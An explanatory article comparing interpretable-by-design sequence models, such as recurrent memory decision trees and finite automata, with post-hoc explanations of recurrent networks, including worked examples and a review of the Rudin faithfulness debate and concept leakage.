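# Interpretable-by-Design Sequence Models Compared with Post-Hoc Explanation of Recurrent Networks

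## Sequence models, hidden state and decision trees

A sequence model is a program that takes in a series of inputs, such as characters, sensor readings or daily sales, and produces outputs as it goes. The right output often depends on a much earlier input, so the model must store information about what came before. Recurrent neural networks store it as a list of numbers called the hidden state or memory. Training determines how those numbers change from step to step, and nobody assigns them a meaning. To find out why such a network gave a particular answer, people can analyse it after training with a separate method, or they can instead build a different kind of model whose rules a person can read.

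### A task that needs memory

*Decision Trees That Remember* (Marton and Schneider, 2025) tests a decision tree with its own memory on a small sign-recall task. Each sequence opens with a number between -0.5 and 0.5, followed by several steps of zeros with a little random noise, and then a trigger, the value 1. At the trigger, the model must output the sign of the first number, +1 or -1. At every other step it must output 0. The delay is fixed at five steps in some versions and varies between three and seven in others. In some versions, the trigger arrives on a separate input channel.

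With a delay of five, one sequence is 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, and the correct outputs are six zeros and then +1. A guesser that always outputs 0 before the trigger and flips a coin at the trigger gets 6.5 of the 7 steps right on average, or about 93%. Marton and Schneider report the same figure for their informed-guess baseline, so only the last few percentage points of accuracy on this task measure memory.

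The simplest way to give a model access to the past is a memory window, which supplies the last L inputs along with the current one. Any prediction method can use a window, including methods with no memory. In the sequence above, the first number lies six steps before the trigger. A window of six includes it, but a window of five contains only zeros and noise. With the shorter window, the model cannot distinguish a sequence that began with 0.3 from one that began with -0.3 when it has to answer, so it can do no better than chance. More training data would not help, because the information is missing from the input. For a delay of d steps, L must be at least d + 1, so whoever chooses L has to know the longest delay in advance.

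The same thing happens with real data. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a pretrained forecasting model, Chronos, windows of different lengths and had it predict a winter peak in electricity demand. The error stayed flat for windows under about 90 days, dropped sharply once the window reached the previous winter's peak, some 275 to 302 days back, and stopped improving past 450 days.

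### Recurrence, gates and attention

A recurrent network replaces the window with a state that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = \phi(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step t, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, $W_x$ and $W_h$ are tables of trained weights, and b is a list of trained offsets. The function $\phi$ is usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. An output layer computes the answer from $h_t$. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can run on a sequence of any length.

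Sign recall is easy to solve by hand in this form. Suppose the trigger has its own channel and one memory unit follows the rule $h_t = \tanh(2x_t + 2h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the number channel and the memory starts at zero. A first input of 0.3 sets the memory to 0.54. During the delay the input is zero, so the memory depends only on its previous value and rises to 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95 before settling near 0.96. A first input of -0.3 likewise takes it to -0.96. The memory then stays there whether the delay lasts five steps or five hundred, and only a first number about as small as the noise risks being recalled with the wrong sign. A second unit that responds only to the trigger controls when the output layer reports the sign.

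That such weights exist does not mean that training will find them. The training signal has to travel back through every step, and over long sequences it tends to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent design that eases this problem. It keeps a second list of numbers, the memory cells, and controls them with gates, which are trained values between 0 and 1. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, describe the gates roughly as switches for updating a cell, resetting it and revealing its content to the rest of the network. In symbols, the cell follows

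$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $g_t$ is the candidate new content, $i_t$ the input gate, $f_t$ the forget gate, $o_t$ the output gate, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. (The forget gate has a misleading name, since a value of 1 keeps the old content.) For sign recall, an LSTM could open the input gate at the first step, hold the forget gate near 1 through the delay, and open the output gate at the trigger. New content enters the cell by addition, which lets the training signal flow back over many steps with less interference.

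Karpathy and colleagues also compared recurrent networks with fixed-window models at predicting the next character of *War and Peace*. A statistical model with a window of 7 characters had a test loss of 1.194 (lower is better), and widening the window to 20 characters did not help (1.195). Their best recurrent network reached 1.077. The 20-character model took up 3 gigabytes on disk, while a recurrent network took up at most 11 megabytes.

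The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, uses attention to access past steps instead. It keeps a separate entry for every past step in its context. To produce an output, it uses a learned function to score each entry against the current step, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the entries. At the trigger, a Transformer could put nearly all its weight on the first position and read the sign from there. It doesn't have to compress the past into a fixed-size state. But the number of entries grows with the length of the sequence, and the computation needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the length, so in practice the context is limited to a window, though a very long one.

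### Why one memory number has no fixed meaning

In the hand-built network, a memory of 0.96 means "the first number was positive" only by convention. If we change the input weight from 2 to -2 and reverse how the output layer uses the unit, 0.96 means "negative" and every answer stays the same. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) proves that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, they can differ only in the order of their units and in signs. The order of units is also arbitrary in a recurrent network. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that we can reorder the units if we reorder the rows and columns of $W_h$ in the same way.

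Relabelling alone would be harmless, since an analyst could work out the labels once and write them down. The bigger obstacle is mixing. Written out for a single unit i, the update is

$$h_{t,i} = \phi\Big(\sum_j W_{x,ij}\, x_{t,j} + \sum_k W_{h,ik}\, h_{t-1,k} + b_i\Big)$$

so each unit takes in every input and every unit's previous value. With 10 inputs and 64 units, one memory number is a squashed sum of 74 weighted terms, and 64 of those terms are themselves mixtures from the step before. Training has no reason to keep the mixtures apart. In language networks, *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that a single input word generally changes almost every hidden unit.

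Some individual cells can be interpreted, though. Karpathy and colleagues found an LSTM cell that tracks line length, starting high and decaying until the next newline, and another that turns on inside quotation marks. The quotation cell kept working over stretches of about 230 characters, although the training signal reached back only 100. But a few such cells are a poor guide to what the whole network computes. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) notes that most units have no clear interpretation, and cites evidence that the interpretable ones matter no more to performance than the rest.

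The weights are no easier to interpret than the units. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) trained tanh networks with 72 units to store and replay eight symbols, then deleted groups of internal couplings defined in a rotated coordinate system. In one network, deleting one group left replay accuracy at 1.00, while deleting another cut it to 0.64. Quite different weight matrices can produce nearly the same behaviour on a task, although the coordinates are not completely interchangeable because tanh rules out arbitrary rotations of the hidden state as exact symmetries.

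### Decision trees and their splits

A decision tree is a nested series of if-then tests that ends in an answer. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, gives an example from a simulated bank. The tree first denies credit to applicants who already have a loan there, then to those with an account balance below 10,354.5. It approves the remaining applicants if they are older than 26.5 and denies the others. If it denies a 25-year-old with no loan and a balance of 12,000, anyone can trace the decision to the age test and see that the same applicant would be approved at 27.

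Each test in that tree is an axis-aligned split, which compares one variable with a threshold ($x_i \geq \tau$). An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold ($w^\top x \geq \tau$). A bank might require that 0.0002 × balance + 0.05 × age be at least 3.2. A 24-year-old with 10,000 just passes, and so does a 34-year-old with 7,500. Axis-aligned splits cut the space of cases into boxes, so a tree that uses them has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small steps. Oblique splits can cut the space at any angle. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* describes an early algorithm, OC1, for building oblique trees that are smaller and more accurate than their axis-aligned counterparts. An oblique split on two variables is manageable, but one on thirty is about as hard to interpret as a hidden unit.

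Splits also differ in how they route a case. A hard split sends it down one branch, while a soft split sends it down both, with weights that add up to 1. These are usually computed as $p = S(w^\top x + b)$, where S is the sigmoid function. The tree multiplies the weights along each path and uses the results to average the outputs of all its leaves. Take a soft version of the bank's tree and an applicant with no loan who narrowly passes the other two tests, with weight 0.6 on the favourable side for balance and 0.7 for age. If the loan test is certain, the weight on approval is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The hard tree would approve this applicant, but the soft tree puts more weight on refusal, 0.58, even though every test favoured the applicant. Because the result combines all the leaves, no single path explains it. Marton notes that reporting only the most heavily weighted leaf makes individual cases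 easier to follow, but the tree as a whole remains just as hard to interpret.

Hard, axis-aligned trees are readable only while they are small. A full tree has 8 leaves at depth 3 and over a million at depth 20. An ordinary tree also has no memory, so on sequences it depends on a window of inputs and fails at sign recall when no window is sufficient. Marton and Schneider's tree avoids this limitation by testing memory values as well as inputs, and by updating the memory values.

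### Finite automata

Finite automata, like decision trees, are readable. A finite automaton has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input. The standard small example determines parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even".

| Current state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
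|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to odd, odd, even, odd, so the answer is odd. Unlike a list of trained weights, the table is a complete account of what the machine does on strings of every length. A model that sees only a fixed window of the input cannot compute parity, because flipping one bit outside the window reverses the answer.

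Parity is also hard for Transformers, for a different reason. A Transformer may have access to every bit, but it applies a fixed number of layers to each one, while the number of sequential updates the automaton makes grows with the length of the string. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a hybrid that feeds its last state back in at every step. Trained on strings of at most 40 bits, it computed parity at 256 bits with 100% accuracy, while a plain Transformer stayed at chance.

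A finite automaton can also perform sign recall, using three states: empty, positive and negative. The first number moves the machine from empty to one of the other two, the delay leaves it there, and the trigger makes it output the sign. Finite automata cannot count without limit. For example, checking that brackets match at any depth of nesting would require a new state for each depth.

### Readable models, explanations and faithfulness

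A readable model, or a model interpretable by design, is one whose own computation is the explanation. The small credit tree and the parity table are both examples. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation people cannot follow by inspecting it, even if none of it is secret. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, compare deep networks to a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's code can be inspected and every step is deterministic, but in practice nobody can predict the output by reading the code.

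A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe a model that has already been trained. The method might score how much each input contributed to an answer, or fit a small decision tree that imitates the network. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can differ from what the model actually does.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the example of a judge to illustrate the danger of confusing the two. The judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the decision rests on reasoning the model did not use.

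Suppose a flaw in the training data for sign recall makes the noise during the delay average slightly above zero after a positive first number and slightly below zero after a negative one. A network could learn to add up the noise and ignore the first number. The explanation "it answered +1 because the first number was positive" would sound right and would predict the network's output on every sequence with the same flaw. But it would be false, and testing the network on a sequence without the flaw would reveal this.

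An explanation can help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They also hold models described as "inherently interpretable" to the same tests, because that description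 is a claim that needs to be checked.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish faithfulness from reliability, which is whether the model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and argue that the two together still do not show that the world works the way the model does. The path through the bank's tree shows exactly why a 25-year-old was refused, but the tree cannot show whether people under 26.5 are in fact worse at repaying loans.

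## The argument for readable models and the replies to it

Critics of post-hoc explanation doubt that it can give people a faithful account of an opaque model. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, that people who rely on it in a court or hospital cannot tell where, and that a readable model of equal accuracy often exists. The first claim is a matter of logic, but the other two are empirical, and whether they hold varies from case to case.

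### Why a separate explanation is wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, a second model meant to reproduce the behaviour of the first. Nobody needs the original if the surrogate gives the same output on every possible input, because people can use the surrogate and also read it. If the surrogate differs on some inputs, it misdescribes the original on those inputs.

This reasoning applies to surrogates for a whole model, but an explanation can also answer a narrower question, such as why the bank's tree refused the 25-year-old. One answer is "Any applicant under 26.5 is refused." This statement is separate from the tree and shorter than it, yet it is true of every possible applicant, because every branch that someone under 26.5 can reach ends in refusal.

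The path through the tree is a worse explanation of the same refusal because two of its three tests are unnecessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) consistently found unnecessary tests, even in trees from learning methods designed to produce small trees. In a worked example in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), up to 60% of the features on some paths are redundant. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) uses such results to dispute the idea that a readable model is its own explanation.

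That criticism weakens Rudin's argument only a little, because the 2022 paper on redundancy also gives fast algorithms for removing the surplus tests. Such algorithms rarely exist for opaque models. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites proofs that finding explanations both readable and exactly faithful is typically NP-hard or worse, which means that no known method stays practical as models grow. Short, exact explanations can exist for either kind of model, but finding them takes much less computation for a small tree.

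### Whether anyone knows where the errors are

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the original model on 90% of cases. She argues that a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the original. But anyone who can run both models on a case can easily compare their outputs and throw out the explanation when the outputs differ.

A surrogate that agrees with the original model for the wrong reason is harder to detect than one that disagrees with it. Models that predict rearrest usually rely on age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied. A surrogate could use race instead and still reproduce most of the outputs. A defendant would then hear that the prediction depended on race, although the original model never used it. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS,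 a proprietary risk score used in US courts, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin argues that the fit did not support that conclusion.

To settle the matter, someone would have to vary one input to COMPAS, hold the rest fixed and see whether the score changes. Outsiders cannot do that freely because the system is proprietary. Rudin's second premise is therefore strongest where people have only the outputs, and it weakens as they become able to experiment on the model.

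Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so the user cannot tell from them why the classifier ranked one label above the other.

### Whether an equally accurate readable model exists

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS produced from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of 130 entries,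 about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity improves accuracy, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but Rudin reports no difference in performance between readable and opaque models on the contest data. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought larger gains.

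She also gives a general reason to expect such cases. A finite dataset often leaves many models almost equally accurate, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some functions that a simple model can approximate well. Rudin and Carlson (2019) put the conclusion more strongly in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, writing that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate readable model.

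Most of the evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or prior arrests. Raw sensor sequences have no such columns, so only direct comparisons of accuracy can show how far the claim extends to sequence models. Rudin's policy proposals do not depend on the claim holding everywhere. One would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of readable models on the same task.

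### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Guide Labs, which builds language models with readable parts, has turned the case for readable design into a formal definition. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so post-hoc methods look for meaningful units, or a sensible response to missing inputs, that nothing in training encouraged. They define a model as inherently interpretable if its training makes five conditions hold for a stated type of explanation and a stated set of interventions, which are possible changes to the model's inputs or internal variables.

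Suppose a language model gives the next word "goal" a raw score, or logit, of 4.0. The explanation divides that score among two named concepts and a remainder:

$$4.0 = 2.4 \text{ (sport)} + 0.9 \text{ (business)} + 0.7 \text{ (remainder)}$$

| Condition | What it requires | How the "goal" explanation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation help compute the output | A separate classifier detects "sport" in the hidden state, but the model never uses it |
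| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention | Removing "sport" changes the score by much less than 2.4 |
| Validity | Training covered the states that the intervention creates | The model has never run with "sport" set to zero |
| Interpretation | The human label describes what the variable encodes | "Sport" also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The named variables account for a set share of the prediction | The remainder supplies most of the score |

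Agreement is the condition with a direct numerical test. If $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change in score that the explanation predicts and $\Delta\ell$ is the change that occurs when someone runs the altered model, the condition is

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \leq \xi$$

for a tolerance $\xi$ chosen in advance. The explanation above predicts that setting "sport" to zero will lower the score by 2.4. If the score drops from 4.0 to 1.6, the prediction is exact. If it drops only to 2.9, perhaps because another part of the network compensates, the observed change is 1.1 and the prediction misses by 1.3. With a tolerance of 0.2, the explanation fails. A model that computes its score as a plain sum of contributions passes automatically, because removing one term changes the total by exactly that term.

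Coverage in the example is 3.3 out of 4.0, or 82.5%, which would meet a threshold of 80% but not one of 90%.

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. An explanation can pass the numerical tests and still have misleading labels. The definition also implies a milder criticism of post-hoc methods than Rudin's. Under it, a post-hoc explanation could be right about a particular model, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will be. People can test agreement on any model they can alter and run.

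### Equally accurate models with contradictory explanations

The abundance of good models that gives Rudin hope is also a problem for explanation. Suppose a lender measures balance and income in standard units, with 0 as the average, and the two are always equal in its data. Model A scores applicants by balance alone. Model B doubles the income and subtracts the balance. Both models give every applicant in the data the same score.

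An applicant with a balance of 1 and an income of 1 scores 1 under either model. Her balance contributes +1 in model A, but in model B it contributes -1 and her income contributes +2. She would conclude from model A's explanation that she should save more, and from model B's that savings count against her. Each explanation is perfectly faithful to its model. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Brunet and colleagues found such reversals between models of nearly identical accuracy, with no way to predict when they would occur.

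Guide Labs responds by deciding before training starts which concepts the model will use, what a missing input means and how contributions combine. That makes explanations from different training runs easier to compare, but it cannot make them agree. Models A and B are both readable and share the same two variables, zero point and rule of addition, yet they contradict each other. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can produce a completely different model, but sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them.

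How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The applicant needs to know how the lender's model scored her, so an explanation of a rival model is irrelevant. A researcher who wants to know whether savings predict repayment cannot rely on either model's explanation alone.

### When an approximation is enough

Defenders of post-hoc methods can accept that an explanation is partly wrong and still argue for using it. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations should aim for understanding, because strictly true explanations are impossible for many models. Oh compares post-hoc explanations to scientific models, which simplify on purpose and remain useful as long as scientists know their limits. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that approximations can improve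 doctors' working understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Oh's main case is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Klein and colleagues trained networks on tissue images and used attribution methods to see which features the networks relied on. These methods highlighted the fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. The researchers then measured the distances directly and found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after accounting for age, sex and body mass index. Because the explanation only suggested where to look, the measurements would still stand if it had misdescribed the network.

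This reply works against Rudin's second premise when people can check the result without relying on the explanation. It does little for a defendant, who needs the actual reason for a score and has no equivalent of a tissue measurement to check it against. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) similarly distinguishes predicting what will happen next, for which approximate rules may be enough, from precisely diagnosing a fault, which may require the causal chain.

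Oh also argues that readable models are approximations, because they simplify the world just as a surrogate simplifies a network. That is true, but a surrogate approximates a model that is itself an approximation. If an opaque model answers 85% of yes-or-no cases correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 90% of them, the surrogate could be right on anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on where the disagreements fall. Oh concedes that his defence rests on one main case study and offers no measure of how close an approximation must be.

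### Models already in use

A readable replacement cannot explain a decision that an opaque model has already made. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that this makes post-hoc methods valuable in legal proceedings, where someone may have to account for a past decision. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), defenders of post-hoc methods also see readable designs as always catching up with the best opaque models, and prefer tools that will work on future models.

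The need to explain past decisions does not refute Rudin's third premise, but it limits what follows from it. The existence of an equally good readable model is a reason to deploy that model from now on, but it does not help a court learn why the old model decided as it did. The need for an explanation also does not make the available explanations correct. Critics in the same debate answer that good intentions are of little value if nobody can guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model.

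Experiments on the old model can partly solve this problem. If investigators still have the model, they can rerun the disputed case with one fact changed and see how the model itself responds. They can also alter its internal components. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, judge that such interventions give more faithful local explanations than surrogates do, but are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model.

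### Concept leakage

The readable parts of a model can carry information that their labels do not describe. This problem is best documented in concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts from an input and then use only those predictions to reach an answer. A bird classifier might predict "black wings" and "medium-sized" before predicting the species.

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and "has black wings" is the only concept available. A classifier given the true concept value, "yes" for both, could only guess, with 50% accuracy. But the concept predictor outputs probabilities. If it gives about 0.91 for the first species and 0.97 for the second, the final step can learn to use that difference to tell them apart and reach 100% accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy gained over the best possible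 with the true concepts, here 50 percentage points.

Leakage can also cause a user's correction to introduce an error. A user who sees 0.91 for a bird with obviously black wings might set the value to 1. That is closer to 0.97, so the classifier may switch from the right species to the wrong one. One remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, called hard concept bottleneck models. Rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.97 into "yes", which removes the hidden signal and the accuracy that depended on it.

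A low leakage score does not prove that a model bases its answer on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on one training run each. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for extra information about the answer, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that predicts its answer from the image without using its concepts.

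*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. On a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a model with minimal leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed variables reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well. Its training included an extra penalty for wrong answers when the concepts were set to their true values, which pushed it to use the concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the low-leakage model, compared with 4.5 between two training runs of the low-leakage model. Without the penalty, the average fell to 2.0.

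The overlap shows that the model uses its named concepts in a similar way, but not what the 500 unnamed variables contribute, and many small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The accuracy figures matter more for Rudin's third premise. When the named concepts are incomplete, a designer may have to choose between a model that people can read fully and one that performs well. Her three-rule list avoids this problem because its inputs are recorded facts such as age, rather than learned concept values that could hide information. A sequence model's memory values are learned, so whether they have any human meaning must be checked separately.

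### Guarantees that cover chosen questions

Models called "readable" differ in how much of them can be read. A person can read every step of Rudin's rule list, but only the final addition in the Guide Labs design, where a large Transformer produces the concept values. A reader can see that "sport" added exactly 2.4 to the score for "goal", but not how the Transformer computed the value for "sport". Madsen and colleagues likewise describe inherent interpretability as a targeted guarantee for specified questions that does not extend to every neuron or attention head.

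Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on the user. They define a model as interpretable to someone who would reason to the same result from the same inputs, expressed in human terms. If the results match on only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable. Checking every combination of inputs quickly becomes impossible, since 100 yes-or-no inputs allow about $10^{30}$ combinations.

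Evidence that a small rule list matches an opaque model therefore does not show that a Transformer with a readable last step would also match one, or vice versa. Partly readable models also still rely on post-hoc methods. To work out which input words mattered, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that others developed for ordinary trained networks. Their model learned during training what a missing word looks like, which meets the validity condition. But the exact arithmetic of the concept layer does not extend back to the input words, so agreement has to be measured for the word scores.

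## How a decision tree with memory reads and writes its state

Marton and Schneider's Recurrent Memory Decision Trees (ReMeDe Trees) are decision trees with memory. The same tree runs once at every time step. It takes the current input and the memory from the previous step, then follows a single path to a leaf, which gives an output and an update to the memory.

### One time step

Let $x_t$ be the list of inputs at step t and $m_{t-1}$ the list of memory values left by the previous step. All memory values start at zero. Every split is hard and axis-aligned, and compares one entry from either list with a threshold. For example, one split might test whether input 2 is above 0.5, and the next whether memory 1 is below -0.23.

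Suppose the path ends at leaf j. The leaf holds a fixed output $y_j$, a list of gate parameters $c_j$ with one entry per memory value, and a table of weights $W_j$ with one row per memory value and one column per input. The output is simply $y_t = y_j$, and the new memory is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \text{round}(\sigma(c_j)) \odot \tanh(W_j x_t)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps each gate parameter to a number between 0 and 1, and rounding makes it 0 or 1. If the gate is 1, the tanh term is added to the old memory value; otherwise the value stays the same. Each memory value has its own gate, so a leaf can write to one and keep the others.

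An LSTM recomputes its gates at every step from the input and the hidden state. A forget gate that stayed at 0.99 would shrink a stored value to 37% of its original size over 100 steps. In a ReMeDe tree, the gates $c_j$ are constants at each leaf, so a reader can replace each one with "write" or "keep", and a kept value does not shrink.

The update has no forget gate, so a leaf can erase a stored value only by adding its opposite. The parity task shows how this works. A hand-built tree with one memory value needs four leaves:

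| Input | Memory before the step | Output | Write weight | Change to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.5 | even | gate is 0 | none |
| 0 | 0.5 or above | odd | gate is 0 | none |
| 1 | below 0.5 | odd | 20 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5 or above | even | -20 | -1 |

Since tanh(20) is almost exactly 1, the input bits 1, 0, 1, 1 set the memory to 1, 1, 0, 1 in turn, and the tree outputs odd, odd, even, odd. The tree's four leaves match the four cells of the parity automaton's table.

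Each write changes a memory value by less than 1, but the total has no upper limit, so the memory can also count arbitrarily high, which a finite automaton cannot do. If an opening bracket has the input value 1 and a closing bracket -1, one leaf with a large weight can keep a running count of open brackets at any depth. A second leaf, used when the memory is below -0.5, would stop the count once a closing bracket came too early.

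The write term has no constant, so it equals tanh(0) = 0 when all inputs are exactly zero. No leaf can then change the memory, whatever its gates. A ReMeDe tree therefore can't measure how long its inputs stay at zero unless its designer adds an input that is always 1.

### Tracing a learned tree

Marton and Schneider publish one small tree that their method learned for sign recall with a fixed delay of five steps. They limited it to a depth of 4 and a single memory value. Its root tests whether the memory is below -0.23. The next test is whether the input is above 0.5, which detects the trigger. If there is no trigger, the tree writes only when the memory lies between -0.23 and 0.13. Written out as rules, the tree comes to five cases:

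| Memory before the step | Input | Output | Change to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| below -0.23 | 0.5 or below | 0 | none |
| below -0.23 | above 0.5 | -1 | none |
| -0.23 to 0.13 | 0.5 or below | 0 | add tanh(37.63 × input) |
| above 0.13 | 0.5 or below | 0 | none |
| -0.23 or above | above 0.5 | +1 | irrelevant, as the sequence ends |

Take a sequence that opens with -0.3, continues with five steps of noise and ends with the trigger:

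| Step | Input | Memory before | Gate | Memory after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.3 | 0 | 1 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | -0.01 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | -0.01 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | -1.00 | 0 | -1.00 | -1 |

At step 1 the memory is 0, which falls inside the writing interval, so the tree adds tanh(37.63 × -0.3) = tanh(-11.29) to it. This value differs from -1 only in the tenth decimal place. From then on the memory is below -0.23, and every leaf the sequence reaches has a gate of 0. The trigger at step 7 leads to the leaf that outputs -1. If the first input were 0.3, the memory would become 1.00 and the trigger would produce +1.

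Marton and Schneider's diagram, which traces a first input of -0.25, is consistent with this account. The gate is 1 and the weight is 37.63 at the first step, and the gate is 0 during the delay and at the trigger. The diagram shows the stored value as -0.99, although the formula gives -0.99999999, so the last digits seem to have been cut off rather than rounded. During the delay, the active leaf has a write weight of -1.63, which has no effect because the gate is 0. A reader who looked at weights without checking gates would misread the leaf.

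At the first step the memory is 0, which is not below -0.23, so every sequence starts on the right branch. That branch therefore covers sequences with nothing stored yet as well as those with a positive number in memory. Marton and Schneider mention only the second case when they write that the root separates sequences with a negative first number, on the left, from those with a positive one, on the right. They also write that the update follows "the left path", which can only mean a left turn below the root.

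With that correction, a memory value near -1 means "negative", 0 means "empty" and a value near 1 means "positive". These are the same three states as in the finite automaton for sign recall. Under these rules, the length of the delay makes no difference once the memory is near -1 or 1, although first numbers very close to zero need a separate check.

The weight of 37.63 helps the tree distinguish a stored number from an empty memory. Marton and Schneider also draw a minimal tree by hand, with a write weight of 1 and a test for whether the memory equals zero. A threshold split cannot test for equality, so the learned tree uses two thresholds to mark off an interval around zero. With a weight of 1, a first number of -0.1 would move the memory only to -0.10, which is still inside the interval, so the tree would add noise to it during the delay. With a weight of 37.63, the same number moves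 the memory to -0.999, well outside the interval.

### Simple tests on mixed memories

The splits of a ReMeDe tree test one variable at a time, but the writes do not have to. Each row of $W_j$ forms a weighted sum of all the inputs. Suppose a machine has sensors for temperature and vibration, both in standard units, and a leaf writes tanh(temperature + 0.5 × vibration) to an empty memory. A later split asks whether that memory value is above 0.6. This looks like a test on a single variable, but it is equivalent to

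$$\text{temperature} + 0.5 \times \text{vibration} > 0.69$$

at the time of writing, which is an oblique split on past inputs. A hot machine with average vibration (0.8 and 0) and a cooler one that shakes hard (0.2 and 1.2) leave exactly the same memory value, 0.66. With many more sensors, the memory value would be hard to name even though every split in the tree looked simple.

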